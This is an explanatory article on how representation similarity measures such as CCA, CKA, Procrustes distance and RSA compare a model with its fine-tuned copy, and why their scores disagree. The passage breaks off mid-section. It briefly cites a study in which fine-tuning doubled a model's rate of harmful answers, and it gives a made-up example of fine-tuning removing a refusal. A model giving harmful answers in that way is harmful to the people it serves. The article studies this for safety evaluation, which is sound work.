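# When representation similarity measures disagree about how much a model has changed

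## What it means to compare the inside of two models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next. Representation similarity measures compare the activations of two networks, or of two versions of one network, and summarize the comparison in a single score. Researchers use these scores to study how a network learns, whether separately trained networks reach similar solutions, and how much further training has changed a model. Several measures are in common use, and one can rate two models as similar while another rates the same two as different.

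The disagreement matters in practice when a developer fine-tunes a model. Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, using a smaller set of prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its computations, to make those responses more probable.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model with 26 layers, with copies trained separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra ran up to 100 fresh examples per task through the original and the copy trained on that task, then compared their activations at three layers. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are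 at right angles, was at least 0.96 for every task and layer. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. After training on logical inference, the similarity of the rewritten activations at layer 22 was only 0.557. For the copy trained to refuse harmful requests, similarity at that layer was 0.980 for the raw activations and 0.707 for the rewritten ones.

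Suppose the developer of that last copy ran safety tests on the original and wants to know whether the results still apply. A score of 0.980 suggests that they do, while 0.707 suggests that the tests should be run again. Both measures are biased in known ways. Chopra's cosine includes any large component that the activations share, which keeps the score high even if smaller differences between prompts have shifted. The autoencoder can exaggerate change because it sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight movement can switch a feature on or off. Its dictionary also comes from the original model and may fit the fine-tuned copy less well. Fine-tuning can also make a model's behaviour worse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that another small model's rate of harmful answers doubled after fine-tuning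 on harmless reasoning data, although a simple classifier could still use the model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### The activation matrix

A layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs one number for a given input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p units. In Chopra's case p is 1,152. Each row shows how the whole layer responds to one input, and each column shows how one unit responds to all the inputs. Some papers put the units in the rows instead.

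*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes each unit by a column of its responses to a fixed, finite dataset, because nobody can list its output for every possible input. A similarity score therefore applies to particular inputs, and two models that look alike on recipes may look different on requests for malware. Language models produce activations at every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose which tokens to compare. Chopra averaged the similarity over all tokens in a text, while Zhu and colleagues used only the last token of each text.

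A made-up layer with two units and four prompts is enough to introduce the other terms.

| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Write a poem | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| How do I pick a lock? | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| How do I bake bread? | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

Centring subtracts each column's average, here 5 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2. This removes what the prompts have in common and leaves their differences. Before centring, the Python prompt and the poem prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.97. After centring, it is −1, the lowest possible value.

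If we plot the four centred prompts with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis, they spread out most along the diagonal from the poem to the Python function. This diagonal is the first principal component, the direction in activation space along which the inputs vary most. The second principal component is at right angles to it and separates the lock from the bread. Both units contribute equally to each component. A singular value measures the spread along a component, and here the two values are 6 and 2. Their squares are 36 and 4, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total variation and the second for 10%. The distinction a safety team would care about, between picking a lock and baking bread, is in the second component.

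Real layers have hundreds or thousands of such directions, and a network may need only a few of them for its task. Raghu and colleagues took a 512-unit layer in an image classifier and kept only 25 directions, chosen by comparing two training runs. The network remained nearly as accurate.

The Gram matrix describes the same points without reference to individual units. It has one row and one column for each input, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activations, found by multiplying them unit by unit and adding the results. The entry for the Python function and the poem is 3 × (−3) + 3 × (−3) = −18. The entry for the lock and the bread is −2, and the entry for any prompt from the first pair with any prompt from the second is 0. An entry is large and positive when the layer places two inputs in the same direction, and large and negative when it places them in opposite directions.

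### Three kinds of comparison

A fine-tuned copy of a model begins with the same coordinates as the original. Unit 17 in the copy started as unit 17 in the original, with the same weights. Chopra could therefore subtract one activation matrix from the other and study the difference directly. Two copies of one parent can also share coordinates. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, compares a model fine-tuned on clean data with another copy of the same parent fine-tuned on data containing wrong labels, typing errors or bad grammar.

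Two models trained from different random starts have no such unit-by-unit correspondence, even if their design and training data are identical. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy task and plotted the most active units of each, which looked unrelated. When they plotted the best-matching combinations of units instead, the plots nearly coincided, apart from some flipped signs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, likewise found that the largest principal components of separately trained image classifiers arrange the test images in similar ways.

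Comparing networks unit by unit can hide how similar they are. For *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained one group of networks on correctly labelled images and another on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal this difference, because each network had learned its own linear transformation of a similar solution.

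Models with different architectures may also differ in width, which makes subtraction impossible. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models that Zhu and colleagues studied have 2,048 and 3,584 units per layer, but their Gram matrices on the same 300 prompts would both be 300 by 300. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a family of measures that use such input-by-input relationships, and notes that they emphasise different aspects of structure.

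This missing correspondence is why most measures ignore rotations. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and reordering them along with their weights doesn't change the network's outputs. Kornblith and colleagues extend the argument to all rotations, because when the random starting weights are drawn with no preferred direction, the final orientation of the axes is also due to chance. A rotation also preserves every distance and inner product between inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note an exception for representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as word embeddings with an axis from "bright" to "dark".

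The case for ignoring rotations is weaker for a fine-tuned copy, because the original coordinates still matter. A developer may have fitted a harmful-prompt detector or a sparse autoencoder to the original model, and these tools read activations in the original coordinates. The model's later layers do too, unless fine-tuning has adjusted them to match the rotation.

The popular measures were developed for the harder comparisons, and the oldest comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced RSA to test computational models against brain recordings when it is unclear which unit corresponds to which cell or patch of a scan. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains, RSA describes a brain region or a model by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, then compares the tables of distances.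 In 2017 Raghu and colleagues applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-correlated directions in two sets of measurements, to deep networks. Their version, SVCCA, first drops the minor directions. A year later Morcos and colleagues objected that SVCCA weights all the remaining directions equally, and proposed a weighted average, PWCCA. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues, who cite RSA as an inspiration, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. In its usual linear form, CKA scores how well two Gram matrices agree. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) put the measures through a common test and found that they disagreed.

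### What "change" can mean

Some of the conflict comes from the word "change", which covers at least four different events. The made-up layer can undergo each of them.

If we turn the graph paper by 90 degrees, the Python prompt moves from (3, 3) to (−3, 3) and the lock prompt from (1, −1) to (1, 1). All four prompts' new activations are at right angles to their old ones, so each cosine similarity is 0, but every entry of the Gram matrix stays the same. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* makes this point about CKA, which would stay near 1 under a pure rotation however low the cosine similarity fell. In that study's models, the two measures showed the same pattern across layers, so such extreme disagreement may be rare in fine-tuning.

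The inputs can move relative to one another. If the second principal component shrinks to a tenth of its size, the lock and the bread move close together, to (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and their entry in the Gram matrix goes from −2 to −0.02. A rotation would have left that entry unchanged.

Shrinking the component doesn't necessarily remove the information that can be read out. A straight line still separates the lock prompt from the bread prompt, so a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could still tell them apart. The difference would be unrecoverable by any classifier only if the component shrank to zero, because both prompts would then land on the same point.

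Finally, how the model uses the information can change. Suppose the next layer triggers a refusal whenever the centred value of unit 1 exceeds that of unit 2. Of the four prompts, only the lock question meets this condition. If fine-tuning removes the rule from the next layer, the model answers the lock question, but the first layer's activation matrix stays the same and every measure gives a perfect score there. Rotating the first layer's activations can also change the model's behaviour. If they turn by 90 degrees and the next layer keeps its old rule, the model explains how to pick a lock and refuses to write a poem, although the first layer's Gram matrix is unchanged.

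A change in how a model uses a representation does show up in later layers. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But models with the same outputs can also have different representations. The noise study found a mild form of this. Training on corrupted data shifted the internal activations even on test examples where the prediction did not change.

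Evidence from language models supports treating how a model uses its representations as a separate question from what it represents. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, affects the way models read out what they represent, including who wrote a text. The models' answers often reversed the ordering found in their representations, which is stranger than failing to report it.

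Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, asked whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the ones that contribute most to a model's performance. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each connection inside a fine-tuned model, they estimated how much the correct answer's lead would shrink if the connection carried corrupted input, and they kept the 400 most important connections. Disrupting these hurt performance far more than disrupting 400 connections chosen at random.

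The activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, not necessarily the ones that had changed most, and the size of a change was only weakly related to causal importance. None of the tasks concerned safety, and the models are small by current standards. Still, a developer who inspects only the layers that changed most could miss the ones the behaviour depends on.

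## The main similarity measures and what each ignores

Every measure in this section compares two activation matrices, X for the first model and Y for the second. Their rows correspond to the same n inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns. We centre the columns first unless stated otherwise.

An invariance of a similarity measure is a transformation of the activations that leaves its score unchanged, so the measure cannot detect it. The main measures differ in which of three transformations they ignore. A rotation turns the whole cloud of activation vectors without changing its shape (reflections count as rotations here). Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others by any amount, as long as it flattens none completely. Rotation and uniform scaling are special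 cases of invertible linear maps.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

To compute canonical correlation analysis (CCA), take a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y. Each sum gives one number per input. Choose the weights that make the two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible, and call the result ρ₁, the first canonical correlation. Then repeat with new weights, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same model. If the narrower representation has p units, the process normally ends after p rounds, and the usual score is the average:

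mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Some papers average the squared correlations instead. Both versions run from 0 to 1.

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map because its weights can undo any stretching. If the lock-and-bread component of the made-up layer shrinks to a tenth of its size, CCA gives it ten times the weight, and the score stays at exactly 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes CCA as measuring whether two representations span the same linear subspace. Raghu and colleagues defended this invariance by arguing that the network's next layer can compensate for such a map. If a map A changes the activations from X to XA, changing the next layer's weights from W to A⁻¹W keeps the output the same.

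CCA counts a direction with almost no variation as much as the main one, even if it holds only noise. To address this, SVCCA finds the principal components of each representation, keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, and runs CCA on those. Scores still range from 0 to 1, but stretching a representation can now move a direction above or below the cutoff. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear maps only if the same subspace is kept.

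Papers set the cutoff differently. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of keeping 99% of the variance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) keeps the top ten components on each side and calls the result simply CCA.

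PWCCA keeps every direction but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from X, scaled to length 1, xⱼ is the j-th column of X, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The weight αᵢ is large when the units of X respond strongly along hᵢ. The score again runs from 0 to 1. It is asymmetric because the weights come only from X, so swapping the models can change the result.

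PWCCA also depends on the orientation of X's axes, because its formula adds up absolute values unit by unit. If one unit carries a direction of size 10, that direction gets a weight of 10. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that two units share it, each contributes 7.07 and the weight rises to 14.1, although the cloud of inputs has the same shape. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence. The formula then gives the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of X's variance explained by the best linear prediction from Y.

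### Linear CKA

Linear CKA compares the models' Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so CKA is the cosine similarity between two Gram matrices, each written out as a single list of numbers.

The made-up layer's Gram matrix has four entries of size 18, four of size 2 and eight zeros. Shrinking the lock-and-bread component reduces the 2s to 0.02. The products of matching entries in the two matrices add up to 4 × 18 × 18 + 4 × 2 × 0.02 = 1,296.16. Dividing by √1,312 and √1,296.0016 gives a CKA of 0.994, so the score falls by only 0.006 even though the lock and the bread have almost merged.

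Kornblith and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that works with units in place of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This version takes less computation when there are more inputs than units. Its numerator sums the squared inner products between every unit of one model and every unit of the other, so comparing the models input by input gives the same result as comparing them unit by unit.

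CKA runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, and uniform scaling, which cancels out in the division, but stretching some directions more than others changes the score. Researchers can replace the inner product with another kernel, meaning another measure of how alike two inputs are. They usually choose the RBF kernel, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that a narrow RBF kernel emphasises local structure. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

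### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance comes from laying one cloud of inputs over the other. The steps are to compute XᵀY, find its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and rotate X by Q = UVᵀ, which brings XQ as close to Y as any rotation can. The squared distance that remains is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where the starred bars mean the sum of the singular values. If the models differ in width, Wu and colleagues pad the narrower matrix with zeros.

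The raw distance starts at 0, has no upper limit and doubles if all the activations double. Ding and colleagues remove this dependence on scale by dividing each centred matrix by its size, after which d² lies between 0 and 2. *Geometric Stability* (2026) turns the normalised distance into a similarity, 1 − d²/2, which simplifies to

Procrustes overlap = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The overlap runs from 0 to 1. Like CKA, it is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to unequal stretching.

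Unlike CKA, the unsquared distance d obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between a base model and its final version can't exceed the sum of the distances covered by each stage of training. Ding and colleagues report the squared distance, which doesn't guarantee this.

Other papers use the name "Procrustes" for different numbers. Wu and colleagues fit the rotation on part of the inputs and report the average correlation between matched units on the rest, repeating this over five splits. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses a Procrustes R² that has no lower bound. A "Procrustes score" of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

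### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares the two models' tables of distances between n inputs. The tables are symmetric, so the n(n − 1)/2 distances on one side of the diagonal are enough. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, usually on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researcher has to choose both the distance and the correlation. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, the original version sets the distance between two inputs to 1 minus the Pearson correlation of their activations. It then compares the lists with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. Wu and colleagues use Pearson correlation for both steps. Squared Euclidean distance is another popular choice.

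In the made-up layer, the squared Euclidean distance is 72 between the Python function and the poem, 8 between the lock and the bread, and 20 for each of the other four pairs. After the lock-and-bread component shrinks, these become 72, 0.08 and 18.02. The Pearson correlation between the old and new distances is 0.997, and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1 because the order of the distances is the same.

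RSA is invariant to rotation with Euclidean distance but not with correlation distance, although Wu and colleagues describe their correlation version as if it were. Klabunde and colleagues correctly list that version as sensitive to rotation. For example, two inputs with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a correlation of −1, so their distance is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41). Unit 1 is now more active than unit 2 for both inputs, so their correlation is +1 and their distance is 0.

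Rotating a layer's activations can change the Pearson correlation between two inputs, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average. The effect is largest with two units. It should usually be much smaller in a layer with thousands of units, where the average is one direction among thousands.

The table brings together the ranges and invariances of the six measures.

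| Measure | Range | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | Only if the same subspace survives the cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | 0 to 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance, raw | 0 upwards | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance, normalised and squared | 0 to 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
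| RSA, Euclidean distance | −1 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | −1 to 1 | No | No | Yes |

### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

CCA and CKA look unrelated in the forms above, but Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both in terms of principal components. Each component has a pattern across the inputs, a list of n numbers showing where each input falls along it. Scale each pattern to length 1, and call the patterns uᵢ for the first model and vⱼ for the second. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the components' variances (their squared singular values). The overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if two patterns match (up to sign) and 0 if they are unrelated. Then

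mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

CCA and CKA use the same overlaps between the two models' components, but CCA counts them equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variance of both components. Suppose two models share one component with a singular value of 10 in both models and another with a singular value of 1 in both. The larger component has 100 times the variance and contributes 10,000 times as much to CKA's numerator.

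Procrustes overlap falls between these extremes. Kornblith and colleagues point out that CKA sums the squared singular values of YᵀX, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. In the same example, Procrustes gives the larger component 100 times as much weight as the smaller.

If we first rescale every component of both models to the same variance, the λs and μs drop out, and CKA equals mean squared CCA for models of equal width. CKA therefore differs from CCA in giving more weight to directions with more variance.

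Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should take into account how much variance each direction carries. Gradient descent learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, at least in simple linear models, and separately trained networks tend to share their largest components. They tested the measures on ten image classifiers that had the same design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. With linear CKA, the match was correct 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA.

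CKA's advantage wasn't consistent in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The same researchers repeated the test on ten translation models, taking activations at four points within each sublayer. At the point where a sublayer's output joins the main stream of activations, mean squared CCA was right 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. Just after the network multiplies each unit by its own learned scale, CKA did better, with 95.6% against 87.8%. CCA is invariant to this rescaling, so its results were identical before and after, while CKA detected a difference in scale between two types of sublayer that was consistent across the networks. The test supports preferring CKA for those image classifiers, but not treating it as the best measure everywhere.

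### Why CCA fails in wide layers

Invariance to every invertible linear map has a more serious drawback. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations when the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs'. If X and Y are two such representations, written as n-by-p matrices of rank n, the measure must give them the same score against any third representation Z.

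The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that maps X to Y. Since X has n independent rows and p columns, we can add p − n rows to make it a square, invertible matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. Because the measure ignores invertible maps, it treats X and Y as the same.

Centring causes the problem with one fewer unit, because each centred column sums to zero, which leaves only n − 1 independent patterns. If the layer in the made-up example had a third unit that, after centring, wasn't a linear combination of the other two, its units could be combined to reproduce any centred pattern over the four prompts. The same is true of any other layer with three such independent units, even one with random activations, so CCA between the two layers would always be 1.

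Real comparisons can easily fall into this range. Chopra's would, with 1,152 units and at most 100 prompts per task. With one averaged list of activations per prompt, CCA would almost certainly give a perfect score no matter how fine-tuning had changed the model. The theorem doesn't cover PWCCA, which lacks the invariance, but PWCCA would also give a perfect score, because it takes a weighted average of correlations that would all equal one. SVCCA would help only if its cutoff kept far fewer components than there are inputs.

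One remedy is to use more inputs. Kornblith and colleagues compared their translation models on 75,804 tokens, far more than the width of any layer. But they note that some image networks have layers with more units than there are training images, and it would be odd for a comparison to need more data than the training did. Measures that ignore only rotation and scaling avoid the problem, since rotating a representation doesn't change its Gram matrix. They still have other biases in small samples, which a later section covers.

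### Two changes with opposite scores

The measures can give very different results. For example, suppose model A has three principal components with singular values 10, 3 and 1. Their squares are 100, 9 and 1, so the components account for 90.9%, 8.2% and 0.9% of the variance. Suppose also that the smallest component separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

In Case 1, model B keeps A's first component and replaces the other two with unrelated patterns of the same size. Only one of the three pairs of components overlaps, so mean CCA is 1/3. The shared component contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the numerator of CKA, and the denominator is 100² + 9² + 1² = 10,082, so CKA is 0.992. The shared component contributes 10 × 10 = 100 out of 110 to Procrustes overlap, so that measure is 0.909.

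In Case 2, model B keeps all three components but reverses their sizes to 1, 3 and 10. Every pattern has a perfect match, so mean CCA is 1. The numerator of CKA is now 100 × 1 + 9 × 9 + 1 × 100 = 281, and dividing by 10,082 gives 0.028. Procrustes overlap is (10 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 10) / 110, or 0.264.

| Measure | Case 1: small components replaced | Case 2: sizes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.33 | 1.00 |
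| PWCCA | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression R² | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 99.5% of variance | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 90% of variance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.03 |

(The PWCCA figure for Case 1 assumes that each unit of A carries one component, which gives weights of 10, 3 and 1. The regression predicts A from B.)

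CKA indicates that model B has hardly changed from A in Case 1 and has almost nothing in common with it in Case 2. CCA finds the larger change in Case 1. CKA is misleading in both cases about whether B still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Case 1 the distinction is gone from this layer, at least for any linear classifier, and in Case 2 it is ten times as large as before. But CCA would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the layer's main features had survived, because it doesn't register that one component shrank from 90.9% of the variance to 0.9% in Case 2.

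SVCCA can agree with either measure, depending on its variance cutoff, which many papers mention only in passing. At a 90% cutoff, each model keeps only its largest component, and the score is 1 in Case 1 and 0 in Case 2. At 99%, each model keeps two components and the models share one of them (the largest in Case 1, the second largest in Case 2), so both cases score 0.5. At 99.5%, each model keeps all three components, and the scores are the same as CCA's.

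Kornblith and colleagues describe a continuous version of the same adjustment, called canonical ridge. It replaces each variance λ with λ/(λ + κ), where the researcher picks κ. With κ at 0, every component counts equally and the result is mean squared CCA. As κ grows, the result approaches CKA. Setting κ to 10 in the worked example gives 0.78 for Case 1 and 0.37 for Case 2. Kornblith and colleagues advise against canonical ridge for exploratory work, partly because tuning κ makes "similarity" more ambiguous. But using mean squared CCA or CKA, the two extremes of κ, also means choosing how much low-variance components should count.

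### When the measures have to agree

Some disagreements between measures are only matters of convention. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances is identical to linear CKA if you centre the distance tables and compare them by cosine similarity.

CKA can be computed from the squared distances between inputs in each representation. The squared distance between inputs i and j equals Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. The first term is constant along each row of the distance table and the second is constant down each column, so centring the rows and columns removes both and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor of −2 doesn't affect the cosine between the two centred tables, so that cosine equals CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses this identity to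 analyse CKA through distances alone.

Without the centring, CKA and RSA can differ a great deal. Suppose one model places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The two sets of positions are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first model and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The cosine similarity between these two sets of distances is 1/3, which Williams gives as the lowest value that uncentred RSA can reach with three points in a plane. Their Pearson correlation is −1.

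Three inputs are an extreme case, and with many inputs the gap between RSA and linear CKA can be small. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models and tested how well each measure separated families with different architectures or training methods. They calculated separation as the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores, divided by the spread of the scores. RSA reached 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, even though their RSA used correlation distance and did not centre the tables.

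*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) also proves a one-way guarantee: if linear CKA is close enough to 1, Procrustes similarity and regression R² must be high as well. In a simplified form of the bound, the squared error left after the best rotation and uniform scaling of X is at most √(2r(1 − c)) of Y's total variance. Here c is the CKA score, and r is the number of independent directions in which the two Gram matrices differ once they are scaled to the same overall size. In Case 1, r is 4 and the bound is 0.26, while rotation alone leaves an error of 20/110, or 0.18. A linear regression does at least as well as rotation with uniform scaling, because that is one of the linear maps it can fit.

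The factor r makes the guarantee weak for wide layers. Suppose two models share one component with a variance of 100, and each has another 100 components with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, but half of each model's variance is unshared, and both Procrustes overlap and regression R² are 0.5. The bound is about 2, which guarantees nothing. With 100 inputs, r can be as high as 99, and this form of the bound falls below 0.1 only when CKA exceeds 0.99995. A CKA of 0.99 between a model and its fine-tuned copy therefore doesn't guarantee that the other measures would be high.

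A perfect linear regression fit between two layers doesn't guarantee a high CKA. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One contains M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has these numbers reversed. Each network divides its output weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical. Linear regression predicts each layer perfectly from the other, but their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for M = 10 and approaches 0 as M grows.

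Yamins and Nayebi think the choice of measure matters less than it seems. They argue that two networks with no redundant parts, trained on a hard enough task, must end up with closely matching features, so a good linear fit implies a match between individual units. For CKA and RSA, the result holds only after removing duplicated features and differences in scale, but published comparisons normally use the raw scores without removing either.

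## Why the measures disagree about small directions in activation space

In this section, a small direction is a principal component along which the inputs vary little. In Case 1 above, CKA stayed at 0.992 after two of a model's three components had changed completely, while mean CCA fell to 0.33. CKA describes the change better if the small directions hold mostly noise, which a measure should ignore. But if they hold information that the network uses, ignoring them hides real changes. Several groups have tried to settle this by experiment, and their answers depend on what they count as a real change.

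### How far one component can move a score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how far each score falls when a single component changes. They replace component k of a representation with random noise of the same variance and compare the result with the original. If λₖ is the variance of that component, then approximately

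drop in Procrustes overlap = λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

drop in CKA = λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Model A from the previous section has components with variances of 100, 9 and 1. Replacing the middle one lowers Procrustes overlap by 0.08 and CKA by 0.008. Replacing the smallest lowers Procrustes overlap by 0.009 and CKA by 0.0001. The smallest component has a ninth of the middle one's variance, so replacing it has a ninth of the effect on Procrustes overlap and 1/81 of the effect on CKA. Mean CCA falls by a third in both cases.

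Some papers convert the overlap to an angle and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, replacing the smallest component lowers the Procrustes score by 0.086 instead of 0.009. This makes small changes easier to see, but it can't change which of two comparisons scores as closer, because a larger overlap always means a smaller angle.

Cloos and colleagues then tested what a high score guarantees. They generated synthetic data by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. The largest component of the recordings appeared in the synthetic data first. The smaller ones appeared at much higher scores when maximising CKA than when maximising angular Procrustes. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. A classifier could tell from the recordings which of the two mattered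 on a given trial, but it did worse on the synthetic data, even when CKA was close to 1. Cloos and colleagues built these data to score highly, so the result doesn't show how much a high CKA usually misses.

In language models, too, a few components can dominate CKA. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that CKA in Llama-2 chat models dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12 and stayed high elsewhere. Comparing only the top three principal components gave nearly the same pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the comparison included the top ten. A curve of CKA scores for such a model may therefore reflect only three of several thousand directions.

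*Geometric Stability* tests more directly whether small directions cause disagreement. It compares CKA with Shesha, a measure of how stable a representation's geometry is, on 2,463 altered versions of encoder representations. Both scores tended to stay high after random projection, which mixes all the original directions into a smaller number of new ones. They diverged when the alteration kept only the top principal components.

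### Matching layers across random starts

The main argument for giving small directions little weight is that they differ by chance between training runs, while the largest tend to be shared. Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers shared only about ten directions in the 64-unit layer before the output, about as many as there were image classes.

The layer-matching test described above uses this idea to judge the measures. Each of the ten image classifiers had nine candidate layers, so guessing would find the right one about 11% of the time. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the best result in the CCA family was 15.1%, for one version of SVCCA. PWCCA did no better than guessing. Mean CCA did much worse, at 1.4%, so it must have systematically given wrong layers higher scores.

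Dropping small directions was not enough to fix CCA. Kornblith and colleagues tried SVCCA with cutoffs from 50% to 99% of the variance, and no cutoff revealed the order of the layers. CKA's success must therefore come partly from how it weights the larger directions. The final division by the size of the Gram matrices also matters, since CKA's success rate fell to 22.2% without it.

Every measure passed the same test on ten translation transformers, scoring at least 36.9%, while guessing among the 12 sublayers would score 8%. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points where the researchers took activations, and reached 96.1% at one of them. The transformers' sublayers all had the same width, unlike the image classifiers' layers, and this may have helped the CCA family.

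### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues proposed judging similarity measures like medical tests, by their sensitivity and specificity. A measure is sensitive if its score responds to changes that affect what the network can do, and specific if its score ignores changes that don't. The researchers began with two simple tests on BERT, a 2018 Google language model used mainly to classify text. Their version had 12 layers of 768 units.

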